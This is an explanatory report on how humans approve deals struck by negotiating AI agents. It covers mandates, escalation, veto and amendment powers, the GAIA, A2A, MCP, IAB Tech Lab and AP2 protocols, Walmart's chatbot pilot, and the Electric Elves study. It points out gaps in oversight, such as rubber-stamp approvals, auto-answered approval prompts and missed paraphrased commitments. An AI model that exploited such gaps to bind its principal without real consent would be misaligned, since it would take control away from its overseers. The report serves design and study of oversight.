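# Human approvers in negotiations between AI agents, and who holds the final decision

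## How a human comes to approve a deal made by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as looking things up, exchanging messages with other parties and placing orders. In an automated negotiation, one or both sides use an agent to send and answer offers. The negotiation can then go from the opening offer to a complete set of terms without a human reading any of it. Many firms still require a human, called the *approver*, to approve the deal before it becomes binding.

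Corporate purchasing has gone furthest in using AI negotiators. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms operator Vodafone use them at scale on binding contracts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, while Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently purchased goods without human approval. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, said in an October 2026 interview that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. According to the journalist 鲍 in *a16z对话*, Lio's agent drafts a proposal in each round, a human checks and confirms it, and customers widen the agent's authority from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands as their trust grows.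 Keil sells the product, so his account of how quickly customers do this deserves some caution. Consumers are further behind: *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer whose assistant haggles with three car dealers' agents over a sedan under $35,000, but sets this in the near future.

### From instructions to a binding order

For example, a purchasing manager's firm might buy a component from a single supplier under a contract that fixes the price per unit, so that only the size of the monthly order is open. The firm now orders 60 units. The manager would like 100, because the production line sometimes stands idle with fewer and boxes pile up in the warehouse with more. The supplier would like to sell as many as it can. Each side has an AI agent.

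The manager's firm is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf her agent negotiates. She is the firm's approver, and for simplicity we assume she wants whatever is good for the firm. In a one-person business, the principal and the approver would be the same person. The *counterparty* is the other side of the negotiation, here the supplier and its agent.

The manager first tells her agent to aim for 100 units. It may confirm any order from 90 to 110 by itself but must bring anything else back to her. These instructions and limits make up the agent's *mandate*. The supplier's agent then opens at 150, hers answers with 95, and after some rounds they settle on 120. This agreement is tentative and binds neither side. Because 120 is outside the mandate, her agent sends her the terms in a short message and asks her to approve or reject them. Passing the decision to her in this way is called *escalation*.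 If she approves, the agent sends the purchase order, the supplier confirms it, and both firms are bound. If she rejects the terms, the present order of 60 stands.

Had the agents settled on 105, the order would have gone through without her, and her decision would have come earlier, when she wrote the mandate. Some commercial systems work mainly in this way. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, follows a retailer that wants new outdoor furniture for its store fronts. Software from Pactum analyses the request and similar earlier ones, drawing on market prices and other data within parameters that the client has set. A chatbot then sends the bidders terms, perhaps in three versions, and each bidder answers yes or no. If the terms fall within the target range, the purchase goes ahead; otherwise the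 bargaining continues. In that account, the human decides by setting the range. One reason to work this way is that a single bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, and nobody could read all the results carefully.

### What a deal is worth to each side

The 60 units in the example are the *fallback*, the outcome if the approver rejects the proposal or the agents never agree. A similar idea in negotiation is the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA), and Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, counts thinking about it as part of any proper preparation. The fallback and the BATNA can differ. If the manager could buy from a second supplier on good terms, her best alternative would be better than the 60 units she is left with if she simply rejects the proposal.

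Much of the case for using agents depends on what the firm would get without them. Keil argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases under $50,000, which large companies used to leave unnegotiated for lack of staff, because any negotiation is better than none. This holds as long as the agent cannot commit the firm to something worse than the bill it would have paid without negotiating. The manager's mandate meets that condition, since any order from 90 to 110 suits her firm better than the present 60. An order outside those limits, which needs her approval, may be worse than the present one, and some arithmetic shows at what point it becomes worse.

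Suppose her firm loses $10 a month for each unit above or below her ideal order of 100. Staying at the present 60 then costs $400 a month, and so would ordering 140. So 140 is her upper *reservation value*, the point at which a deal is worth exactly as much to her as no deal. *Surplus* is the gain from a deal over no deal. Her firm's surplus from an order of *q* units is 400 − 10 × |*q* − 100| dollars. If the supplier earns $5 on each unit beyond 60, its surplus is 5 × (*q* − 60) dollars.

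| Order size | Manager's firm | Supplier | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (fallback) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| 120 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| 140 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| 170 | −$300 | $550 | $250 |

Both sides do better with a deal than without one if the order is between 60 and 140 units. Eidenmüller uses the standard term for such a range, the "zone of possible agreement". The two firms' interests still diverge within it, because the supplier gains from every unit the agents add and the manager loses from every unit past 100. At 170 units, the supplier would earn more than the manager's firm would lose, so the firms would be better off taken together, but the manager should still refuse. A large joint surplus therefore does not prove that a particular principal got a good deal.

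### Four powers in the "final say"

"Final say" over the 120 units covers four separate powers, and the manager can hold some of them without the others.

To *propose* is to offer a particular order size. In the example the agents do this, and the manager sees only one of the sizes that would have suited both firms. To *amend* is to change the proposal. If she answers 120 with 100, the agents must either conclude on 100 or resume bargaining from it. A *veto* is the power to reject a proposal but not to change it. With only a veto, the manager chooses between 120, which gains $200, and 60, which gains nothing, so she approves 120 if she is sensible. If she could amend, and the supplier would take any order that beats its own fallback, she could have her 100 units and the full $400. Her approval therefore shows that she prefers 120 to 60, but not that she would have chosen 120 herself.

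The remaining power is to *stop* a deal already under way, either by breaking off the bargaining or by recalling the order after the agent has sent it. A deal that needs the human's approval can't go ahead if she doesn't respond, but one she can only stop goes ahead unless she acts. A manager who spends the afternoon in a meeting can still veto a deal awaiting her approval at five o'clock, but she may be too late to stop an order that didn't need it.

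### Who proposes, who decides and who watches

Humans and machines commonly divide these powers in a few ways. For a bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) built three forms of AI assistance that cover most of what is in use. With an *Advisor*, the AI proposes and the human decides. The manager's system would suggest answering the supplier's 150 with 95, and she would choose whether to send that offer. With a *Coach*, the human proposes and the AI comments. She would type 95 herself, and the system would warn her before she sent it that such a low figure may stall the talks. With a *Delegate*, the AI decides and the human watches. Zhu and colleagues note that ordinary chatbots resemble the Advisor and that products such as ChatGPT Agent resemble the Delegate. The programming agent Claude Code has comparable settings that let it plan, ask before each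 edit, or edit automatically.

Zhu and colleagues say that a human with an Advisor "retains veto power". Their participants could also modify the suggested offers, which this report calls the power to amend. This difference matters when applying their results to an approver who can only approve or reject a deal.

How often the human steps in also matters. The purchasing manager's agent acts as a Delegate through all the rounds of bargaining and becomes an Advisor only at the end, when it presents 120 and asks for approval. Lio's new customers confirm every round, whereas the expert at Maersk approves the final agreement. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but Lio's customers can change the course of the negotiation while it is still under way.

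The three patterns come from engineering work on remote control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how the human operator's role in controlling underwater vehicles with mechanical arms changes with the degree of automation. They defined ten levels, from the human doing everything to the computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell the human. At level five, which roughly matches the veto, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, which roughly matches the power to stop, the computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.

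The ladder's weakness is that it has a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined it by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This version is more useful for negotiations. The manager's agent reads the stock figures, forecasts demand and picks the offers, and only sending the order requires her approval. The agent therefore handles the first three stages, which also produce the message she relies on when she approves the order. The ladder doesn't show this, because it simply places her at level five, where she appears firmly in charge.

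### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. They wrote about firms, and their "agent" is a human subordinate. A superior can always overrule the subordinate, they argue, but will refrain if the subordinate is much better informed and the two want roughly similar things. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Timing can produce the same result. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who take no interest until the finished thesis arrives, when they usually have to accept it. An approver who first hears of a deal after the agents have struck it is in a similar position.

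The manager has formal authority over the 120 units, but her real authority depends on what she knows and can do. If she remembers that the line uses about 100 units a month, looks up the cost of storage and concludes that 120 is tolerable, the decision is hers, at least within the choice that a veto allows. If she knows only what is in the message, control lies with her own agent or, more worryingly, in part with the counterparty, whose agent pushed the number up from 95. The same question of who in fact decides, regardless of who has the right to, arises at every step from the mandate to the binding order.

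The extreme case is the *rubber stamp*, an approver who would have given the same answer to a bad proposal. This is narrower than the everyday sense of somebody who always says yes. It also differs from Aghion and Tirole's usage, in which a poorly informed superior "rubber-stamps" a proposal because she reasonably fears picking something worse. Suppose the agents had settled on 170 units instead of 120, which would leave the manager's firm $300 a month worse off than the fallback. A manager who approves 120 but would have refused 170 has exercised some judgment, even if she took only ten seconds, while one who would have approved either has exercised none. The two managers will have identical approval records as long as the agent brings back only good deals.

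## Roles, limits and consent steps in negotiation protocols

The purchasing manager told her agent to confirm only orders between 90 and 110 units. That limit works only if software stops the agent from confirming an order for 120. This check can be part of a *protocol*, a shared set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. A protocol can specify who may make a binding offer, when the agent has to ask a human, and what the human can answer. Most protocols now in use cover only some of this. One published design covers a negotiation from the first question to the final terms, so it is useful for seeing where a human can take part.

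### GAIA, a design for the whole negotiation

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) sets out an architecture for companies that want a language model to screen and bargain with suppliers, job candidates or other outside parties. Its three essential roles are the Principal, the Delegate and the Counterparty. In GAIA, the Principal is always a human. The Delegate is the AI agent, which has to ask before it goes beyond its limits, whereas the Delegate in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues has more freedom. Two more roles are optional. The Critic, also an AI, suggests tactics to the agent, and the Moderator classifies what is happening in the conversation and enforces the safety rules. The human's corrections take precedence over the Critic's advice, so if a hiring manager has ruled out relocation assistance and the Critic recommends mentioning it, the agent leaves it out.

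A GAIA negotiation moves through a fixed series of states. It starts with one multiple-choice question, such as whether order volume, delivery time or payment terms affect the supplier's price most. The agent then collects further facts in SCREEN, exchanges offers in NEGOTIATE and puts the result together in SUMMARIZE. The negotiation can end in four states: AGREE, NO_DEAL, ESCALATE (a human must look at the case) and STALL (the exchange has timed out). The agent can enter ESCALATE or STALL at any point. Zhao and Li list ESCALATE as an end state, but in their own example the agent returns to the candidate once the manager has answered, so it works more like a pause.

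Between SCREEN and NEGOTIATE there is a gate. The system keeps a checklist of the facts it needs and computes a Task-Completeness Index (TCI):

TCI = number of required facts known ÷ number of required facts

In one example, a recruiter's agent needs six facts: work authorisation, time-zone coverage, compensation range, start date, role title and key skills. If it knows four of them, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. With the gate at 0.7, the agent has to ask at least one more question before it may make an offer. A fifth answer raises the index to 0.83, which is enough to pass the gate. The gate keeps the agent from naming a figure too early, which can anchor the talks too high or too low. Zhao and Li suggest 0.7 as a default and 0.85 for medical devices, where a buyer should confirm that the product complies with regulations before discussing its price. Counting all facts equally is a weakness,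 because an agent that knows everything except whether the candidate may legally work in the country also scores 0.83. An optional version of the index gives such critical facts more weight.

Besides the gate, which concerns the information the agent has, a separate *authorisation boundary* limits what the agent may promise and corresponds to the manager's mandate. In a procurement example, the agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and has to escalate if the supplier asks for $62,000. The boundary also covers wording, so the agent may write that the firm is exploring options, but not that the firm commits to ordering 500 units by Friday. Before any message goes out, a check rewrites binding phrases as tentative ones. It marks the draft as needing approval if it contained binding phrases or has terms outside the limits.

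When the agent escalates, the human receives the last few messages, the known and missing facts, the limit at risk, and some options with their trade-offs. Zhao and Li illustrate this with a senior developer who wants $105,000 when the hiring manager has authorised $80,000 to $100,000. The agent offers the manager three options. She can counter at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, ask for a bigger budget, or continue the search, which would delay hiring by two to four weeks. The general design also lets her reply with her own guidance, so she can change a proposal as well as reject it. But because the agent chooses which options to list, she has to think of any others herself, such as $100,000 with a later start date, even if that would satisfy everybody.

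GAIA's formal part contains four *invariants*, conditions that must hold in every negotiation:

1. *No premature bargaining.* The agent cannot move from SCREEN to NEGOTIATE while the index is below the gate.
2. *Monotone information.* The index never falls, because the system never forgets a fact.
3. *Safety preflight.* Every message to the counterparty either passes the check for binding language and limits or triggers escalation.
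4. *Liveness under cooperation.* If the counterparty keeps responding and the Moderator remains confident enough in its classifications, the negotiation reaches an end state in a finite number of rounds.

The safety preflight matters most to an approver, but it works only as well as the software that recognises commitments. Zhao and Li point out, about earlier safeguards, that a classifier trained on commitment phrases may miss paraphrases. For example, "we'll have the truck ready for your 120 on Friday" contains none of the usual words of agreement, yet a supplier could reasonably start production because of it. The rule on information also has a gap, because the system never forgets a fact, and that fact may be false or out of date. If a supplier contradicts itself, the agent should ask again, but the index does not change.

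The specification is also not entirely clear about whether a human must approve the final agreement. The preflight check marks any binding language for approval, whatever the price, which would mean that a human approves every deal. But the rule for entering AGREE requires only that the commitments lie within the agent's authority, which would let the manager's agent settle on 105 units without her. A firm that adopted GAIA would have to decide which rule to follow.

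GAIA is a specification, and nobody has yet shown how well it works. Zhao and Li propose, but do not run, an evaluation that would compare gates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and measure how many more violations occur without the preflight check. Until someone runs it, it is unknown how often binding messages would get past the check or how many escalations a manager would have to handle.

### How existing systems put the question

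Existing software does less than GAIA, but it shows what a request for approval looks like in practice. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers hand each other tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools such as databases and ordering systems, and MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) specifies how a tool can request input from the application's user. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, has built a seller agent that handles offers for a publisher's advertising space. The lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* documents when an employee of the publisher can step in.

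| | A2A | Model Context Protocol | IAB Tech Lab seller agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Whatever the other agent sends, if her own agent passes it on | A message and usually a form, both written by the tool's maker | Buyer, product, price, deal value and the agents' recommendation |
| Allowed answers | Any message | Accept, decline or cancel | Approve, reject or counter |
| Amendment | In a free reply, which the other agent may or may not act on | Only in the fields on the form | Yes, with a new price or other terms |
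| Silence | The task stays open | No approval; closing the window counts as "cancel" | The request expires, after 24 hours by default |

An A2A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can be in one of two interrupted states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines INPUT_REQUIRED as the state in which the agent needs additional user input to proceed. AUTH_REQUIRED means that a credential is missing, such as a login to another system. A human who supplies the credential gives the agent access but does not approve a deal.

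Suppose the manager's agent opens an A2A task with the supplier's agent, which proposes 120 units and sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED. This state guarantees that the task pauses, but not that a human answers. The manager's agent may pass the question written by the supplier's agent to the manager or answer it itself, and the supplier can't tell from the state which happened, because an A2A "user" can be an agent acting for someone else. According to *Advanced*, a page of documentation for AG2, a framework that supports A2A, the framework passes the prompt to a function on the client's side and continues with whatever the function returns. In the documentation's example, the function waits for somebody to type an answer, but a developer could also write one that always returns "yes".

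A client can ask the remote agent to cancel an A2A task, but under A2A's rules the request may fail, for instance because the task has already finished. A manager who notices a mistake after her agent has replied may therefore be unable to stop the order.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter about the human's side of the exchange. The application must show which tool is asking, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let users "review and modify their responses before sending". The form determines what they can modify, and it may contain text, numbers, yes/no boxes and lists of choices. If an ordering tool sends a manager a form with the order size filled in as 120, she can change it to 100. If the form has only a box marked "confirm order", she can only approve or refuse the order. The tool's maker therefore decides whether she can amend it, and may know nothing about her negotiation.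 MCP also allows default values for every type of field and recommends that applications fill them in beforehand. This saves typing, but a manager who presses "submit" without reading sends the tool's answer as her own.

MCP distinguishes a refusal from a missing answer. "Decline" means that the user explicitly said no, and the tool might then offer an alternative. "Cancel" means that the user closed the window or pressed Escape, and the tool might ask again later. If the manager closes the window without answering but the supplier is told that she rejected 120 units, the supplier may end the negotiation. "Accept" can also be misread. For payments and passwords, a tool must send the user to a separate web page, and "accept" means only that the user agreed to open that page, so she may still leave without paying.

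The revision of July 2026 changed how MCP tools ask users for input. Many earlier systems kept a network connection open while they waited for the human's answer. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains that this often failed in large organisations because intermediate servers cut off quiet connections and routine software updates shut down the machine that was holding the question. Under the new rules, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes them, the tool ends its reply with a note that it needs input, and the application later repeats the original request with the answer attached. The approver can therefore take her time without keeping a connection open or a machine waiting. A tool may also now ask only while it is handling a request that the user or her agent started, which earlier versions had only recommended. According to Model Context Protocol (2026),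 a user is therefore "never prompted out of nowhere". A question may still surprise her if her agent made the request without telling her.

IAB Tech Lab's gate is the only one of these mechanisms built specifically for deals, and it gives the human approver the most information and options. When a buyer's agent submits a proposal, the seller's AI agents recommend accepting, countering or rejecting it. The system then stores the case and notifies the buyer's agent that approval is pending. In the documentation's example, MediaBuy Corp offers $32.50 per thousand impressions for streaming television advertising, in a deal worth $162,500, which works out at five million impressions. The seller's employee sees these figures next to the recommendation "accept". She can approve the deal, reject it, or counter with, for example, $38 and a minimum of two million impressions.

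"Approve" here applies to the agents' recommendation, so if they advise rejection, an employee who clicks "approve" turns the buyer away. In the example, she also doesn't see the reasons for the recommendation, a minimum price or comparable deals. To judge whether $32.50 is a good price, she has to know the market or look it up elsewhere.

If she does not answer within the time limit, the request expires and the system refuses a late decision. Treating no answer as a refusal is the safer default for a publisher, although a good offer may be lost. That could happen fairly easily, because alerts by email or Slack are still only planned and someone has to check the list of pending cases. The limit is set to 24 hours, but the right length is harder to determine than that setting suggests. If the publisher has not turned the gate on, the agents' recommendation takes effect without human review.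 IAB Tech Lab plans a setting in between, in which deals below a threshold such as $10,000 would go through automatically, much like the manager's orders between 90 and 110 units.

### Signed mandates for payments

An approval in the seller agent's database is of little use to the buyer, who cannot check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines the approval as a digitally signed document that the merchant and the payment firms can verify. AP2 calls these formal records "mandates", whereas the purchasing manager's mandate was what she told her agent.

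A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how the user pays. Both contain a *hash* of the merchant's signed offer. A hash is a short code computed from a document's text, and changing the text changes the code. If a user approves 120 units and somebody then alters the order to 170, the hashes no longer match and the merchant has to reject the mandate.

AP2 allows two ways of giving consent. In a *human-present* purchase, the agent assembles the order and the merchant signs an offer with the exact items and price. The agent passes this offer to a Trusted Surface, a consent screen that must run on predictable code without a language model. The user reads the final terms, identifies herself by a method such as a fingerprint, and signs. The resulting mandates are "closed", meaning they authorise only this purchase.

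In a *human-not-present* purchase, the user signs earlier and sees less. She is shown a set of constraints, such as the kind of item and a maximum price, and signs "open" mandates that contain them. The mandates also include the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then shops without her. When it finds a suitable item, it signs closed mandates itself and presents them together with the open ones. The merchant checks the constraints on the order, and the firm that holds the user's payment details checks those on the payment. To prevent duplicate purchases, the agent may not present the same open mandates elsewhere until it has received a formal rejection. Older articles describe much the same division using the terms "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate", which come from an earlier version of AP2.

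For the consumer who wants a sedan for under $35,000, the two methods lead to different decisions. If she is present, she sees a particular car at $34,900 and can refuse it because she thinks another dealer would go lower. If she signed in advance, the same deal passes every check, even if another dealer would have sold the car for $32,000. The constraints keep the agent under her ceiling but don't measure how well it bargained. Letting a merchant check them also carries a small risk, because the merchant can then read them. By that time it has already signed an offer at a fixed price, but it may remember her ceiling when she needs her next car.

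A user may still have to approve a purchase she authorised in advance. AP2's *Flow Examples* includes an error called *unresolved_constraint*, which the merchant or the payment-details firm can return when it wants the user to approve the final terms herself. In GAIA, escalation depends on the firm's own system detecting that a limit is at stake. In AP2, an outside party can also insist on human approval, which helps if the user's agent has misread its instructions.

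AP2 covers the end of a deal and leaves the bargaining to other protocols. The agent prepares the terms on the consent screen, so the user may see them displayed accurately without learning what else was on offer. AP2 also does not determine who wins a dispute. The signed documents can serve as evidence, but the law determines what an advance authorisation commits the user to.

### Walmart and its smaller suppliers

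The best-documented case of automated supplier negotiation relied on advance authorisation without this cryptography. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), the company's Canadian business began a three-month pilot in January 2021 with a chatbot from Pactum. It invited around 100 suppliers of goods and services for its own use, such as carts and fleet services, and 89 took part. The chatbot asked for discounts or longer payment terms. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart could otherwise end immediately, and sometimes the prospect of more business.

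The chatbot reached agreement with about 57 suppliers, or 64% of the participants. Walmart had calculated that 20% would be enough for the system to pay for itself. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. These are the company's own figures, since Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, ran the project at Walmart. They also compare the chatbot with a weak baseline, contracts that had mostly received no attention.

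Walmart's employees made their decisions before the first message went out. Buyers chose the suppliers, wrote negotiation scenarios and defined which concessions were acceptable in exchange for what, and the legal team checked both the script and the resulting contract. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that buyers then take no part, and the chatbot presents its options to someone on the supplier's staff. Neither article mentions a Walmart employee approving individual agreements. In effect, Walmart committed itself when it set the limits, and the supplier's employee gave the final human approval.

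Human suppliers had a real choice, since they could make counteroffers and think about them for as long as they liked. Most who reached a deal appreciated this. However, they could amend the terms only as far as Walmart's script allowed. Some complained that the script did not let them return to an earlier step, and several would have preferred to meet in person.

Walmart could more easily do without a final approver because its legal team could review in advance the kinds of contract that the chatbot might produce. MIT Sloan Management Review describes such systems as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same result. Nobody can review in advance the messages that a language model composes itself, so GAIA needs a check on every message. In *Capture savings*, Pactum advertises that its current offering has limits that vary by region, category or business unit, and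 promises that anything outside them goes to the client's team.

### What a recorded yes can prove

A well-built protocol can guarantee that no message binds the firm without a recorded approval. Every message that could bind the firm has to pass through the same checkpoint, and the approval has to be tied to the terms in that message. Caldeira shows how to do this for an agent that tries to delete data from a company's database. The server signs a token containing the name of the database, the script to be run and the time. An approval for one database does not work for another, it expires after five minutes, and the server treats an invalid or late answer as a refusal. If the manager's ordering system worked like this, her approval of 120 units would not authorize an order of 170.

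The record should also establish who gave approval, and existing systems differ considerably in how well they do this. In IAB Tech Lab's seller agent, a decision includes a name and a reason, such as "jane@publisher.com" and "Deal value within acceptable range" in the documentation's example. The sender of the request fills in both as plain text, so the publisher needs some other safeguard to be sure that Jane sent the request. AP2's fingerprint and signature are much better evidence. But in one variant described in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's, so a merchant who accepts that signature is relying on the provider's word that the user consented.

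Even a perfect record of this kind does not show that the approver considered the deal. AP2's documents can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but she may have looked at the terms for only two seconds. Jane's reason would fit almost any deal she was inclined to approve. Requiring a longer explanation would not help much, because she could ask a chatbot to write it. And since the agents never brought the purchasing manager a bad order, such as one for 170 units, nobody can tell from the log whether she was approving orders without checking them.

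## When agents hand the decision to a human, and what happens while they wait

The purchasing manager's agent asked her about the order for 120 units because 120 was outside a fixed limit, which doesn't take into account where she is. She can answer in a minute if she is at her desk, but if she is on a flight she may not answer until the evening, and by then the supplier may have sold its spare capacity to another customer. To treat her as a teammate who has other work and sometimes doesn't reply, the agent needs to decide whether to ask, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer comes.

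### When a question is worth the interruption

The simplest rule is to consult the human only when the expected gain from her decision outweighs the burden of interrupting her. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models. The agent first estimates how likely each possible situation is and finds the action with the highest expected value. It then works out what it would do after each possible answer to a question and averages the expected values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the information is the difference between this average and the expected value of acting without asking. The agent asks only if that difference outweighs the burden of asking.

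Suppose the manager's agent is allowed to confirm the 120 units itself but doesn't know whether the warehouse has room. If there is room, the firm ends up $200 better off than with the fallback. If there isn't, it must rent space and ends up $300 worse off. The agent puts the chance of room at 80%, so confirming without asking is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = $100 on average. If the agent asks first, it can confirm only when there is room, which is worth 0.8 × 200 = $160 on average, so the answer is worth $160 − $100 = $60.

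If a full warehouse would cost the firm $1,000 instead, an agent that couldn't ask should turn the order down and gain nothing, so the answer would be worth the whole $160. A rule that made the agent ask whenever its confidence fell below some level would treat both cases the same, because the agent is 80% sure in each. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, Dong and colleagues' rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

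The rule is much older than language models. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), first presented in 1999, used it to decide when a computer should alert its user to an email. It also accounted for delay. People eventually check their email without an alert, so an alert is worth only what the user would lose by waiting until she next checked. If a late reply costs the manager's firm $20 an hour and she would next look in three hours, alerting her now is worth $60, minus the cost of the interruption.

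Both versions leave out the wait for a reply. In Dong and colleagues' version, the user always answers, and in Horvitz and colleagues' version, the user learns what the message contains when the alert reaches her. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for one person at a keyboard, but it causes trouble when other agents and the people they represent can't proceed until the user answers.

### The first version of the Electric Elves

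A research group at the University of Southern California had this problem in its own offices. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the group's system, the Electric Elves, which gave each member a personal agent called Friday. The agents had to decide whether their user would make a meeting on time, whether she was willing to take on an open task such as giving a talk, when to close the auction that assigned such a task, and whether and what to order for lunch. They coordinated schedules rather than bargaining over prices, but as in a negotiation, one side's silence delayed everyone else.

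The first version of Friday learned from each user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand to the user. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the absent user's agent was still waiting for her answer. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself.

Performance improved, but round-the-clock use produced some dramatic failures. One user's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A Friday also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

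When the time limit ran out, decisions went back to the agent, including those it had learned to hand over because it made them badly. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the problem was one-shot transfers of control, in which the agent commits to either deciding or waiting.

### Sequences of asking, waiting and buying time

Their alternative is a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence built from three kinds of step. In step A the agent decides, in step H it hands the decision to the human, and in step D it changes the team's schedule to buy time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The early version of Friday, which had a time limit, followed H(5)A. It asked, waited five minutes, then decided. Another agent might follow HDHA, in which it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, waits longer for a reply, and only then decides. In a negotiation, the agent could carry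 out step D by asking the supplier's agent to hold its offer open until the afternoon.

To compare sequences, the agent calculates the expected utility (EU) of each:

EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, which depends on who has control at that moment. *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of that party's decision, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having kept everybody waiting until then. A step D subtracts a fixed cost and moves the team back to an earlier, cheaper point on the waiting curve. For a strategy in which the human has control until time *T* and the agent then decides, the formula becomes:

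EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + (chance of no answer by *T*) × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the quality of the human's decision and of the agent's.

Suppose the manager knows the production line better than her agent does, so her decision about an offer is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, in hundreds of dollars. She takes two hours to answer on average (a rate of 0.5 per hour), and her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. A delay of *t* hours costs *t*²/2, so the first hour costs 0.5 and the fourth costs 3.5.

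After *t* hours without an answer, waiting loses *t* per hour. The approver's answer arrives at a rate of 0.5 per hour and is worth 4 more than the agent's own decision, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × 4 = 2 per hour. The loss reaches 2 per hour after two hours, so the agent should wait until then and decide itself if she hasn't answered.

| How long the agent waits | Chance that the manager decides | Expected utility |
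|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 6.00 |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 6.78 |
| 2 hours | 63% | 7.47 |
| 4 hours | 86% | 7.08 |
| Without limit | 100% | 6.00 |

The last row shows that the simple rule leaves out the cost of waiting. Her decision is worth 4 more than the agent's, so under the rule, the agent asks her whenever an interruption costs less than 4. But if the agent then waits without limit, the average delay also costs 4, which cancels the gain from asking her.

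Getting more time can help considerably. If the supplier agreed to hold the offer for two hours, so that delay reduced utility only after that, the agent should wait four hours in total, and the expected utility would rise to 9.07. Asking the supplier to hold the offer is worthwhile as long as the request itself lowers utility by less than about 1.6, perhaps through lost goodwill. Scerri and colleagues found that such a step is most useful when the human has a moderate chance of responding, because someone who answers promptly doesn't need the extra time and someone who hardly ever answers won't use it.

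The two-hour limit depends on the penalty for delay growing faster over time. If the penalty were a constant 1 per hour, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the agent should leave the decision with the manager for as long as it took. If it were a constant 3 per hour, the agent should never ask the manager. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that no single sequence is best in every case.

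### From the formula to a working system

A fixed sequence also goes wrong when circumstances change during the wait. Friday's users took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their desks, but an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. Scerri and colleagues therefore used a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities and brings a penalty or a reward.

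For a meeting, the state included the time, the user's location, how many times the meeting had been moved, and whether the user had answered Friday. Friday could ask her, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that she would or wouldn't attend. An algorithm computed the value of each of about 2,800 states from the values of the states that could follow it, and repeated this until the values settled. Friday then looked up the best action for the current state, so its next action could change when the user left her office.

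For a small meeting with the user in her office, the values in the underlying model were 14.8 if the agent decided immediately, 41.9 if it asked her and later took the decision back, and −277 if it waited indefinitely.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The system settled five of seven auctions for a presentation slot, and a human settled the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. None of the catastrophic errors recurred. The deployment had no comparison group, and the developers were among the users, so it is better evidence that people could tolerate such a system than that its timing was optimal.

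Users could also constrain Friday. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations, much as the manager does in her mandate. Some users also changed their own behavior and began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent concluded that they were late and postponed the meeting.

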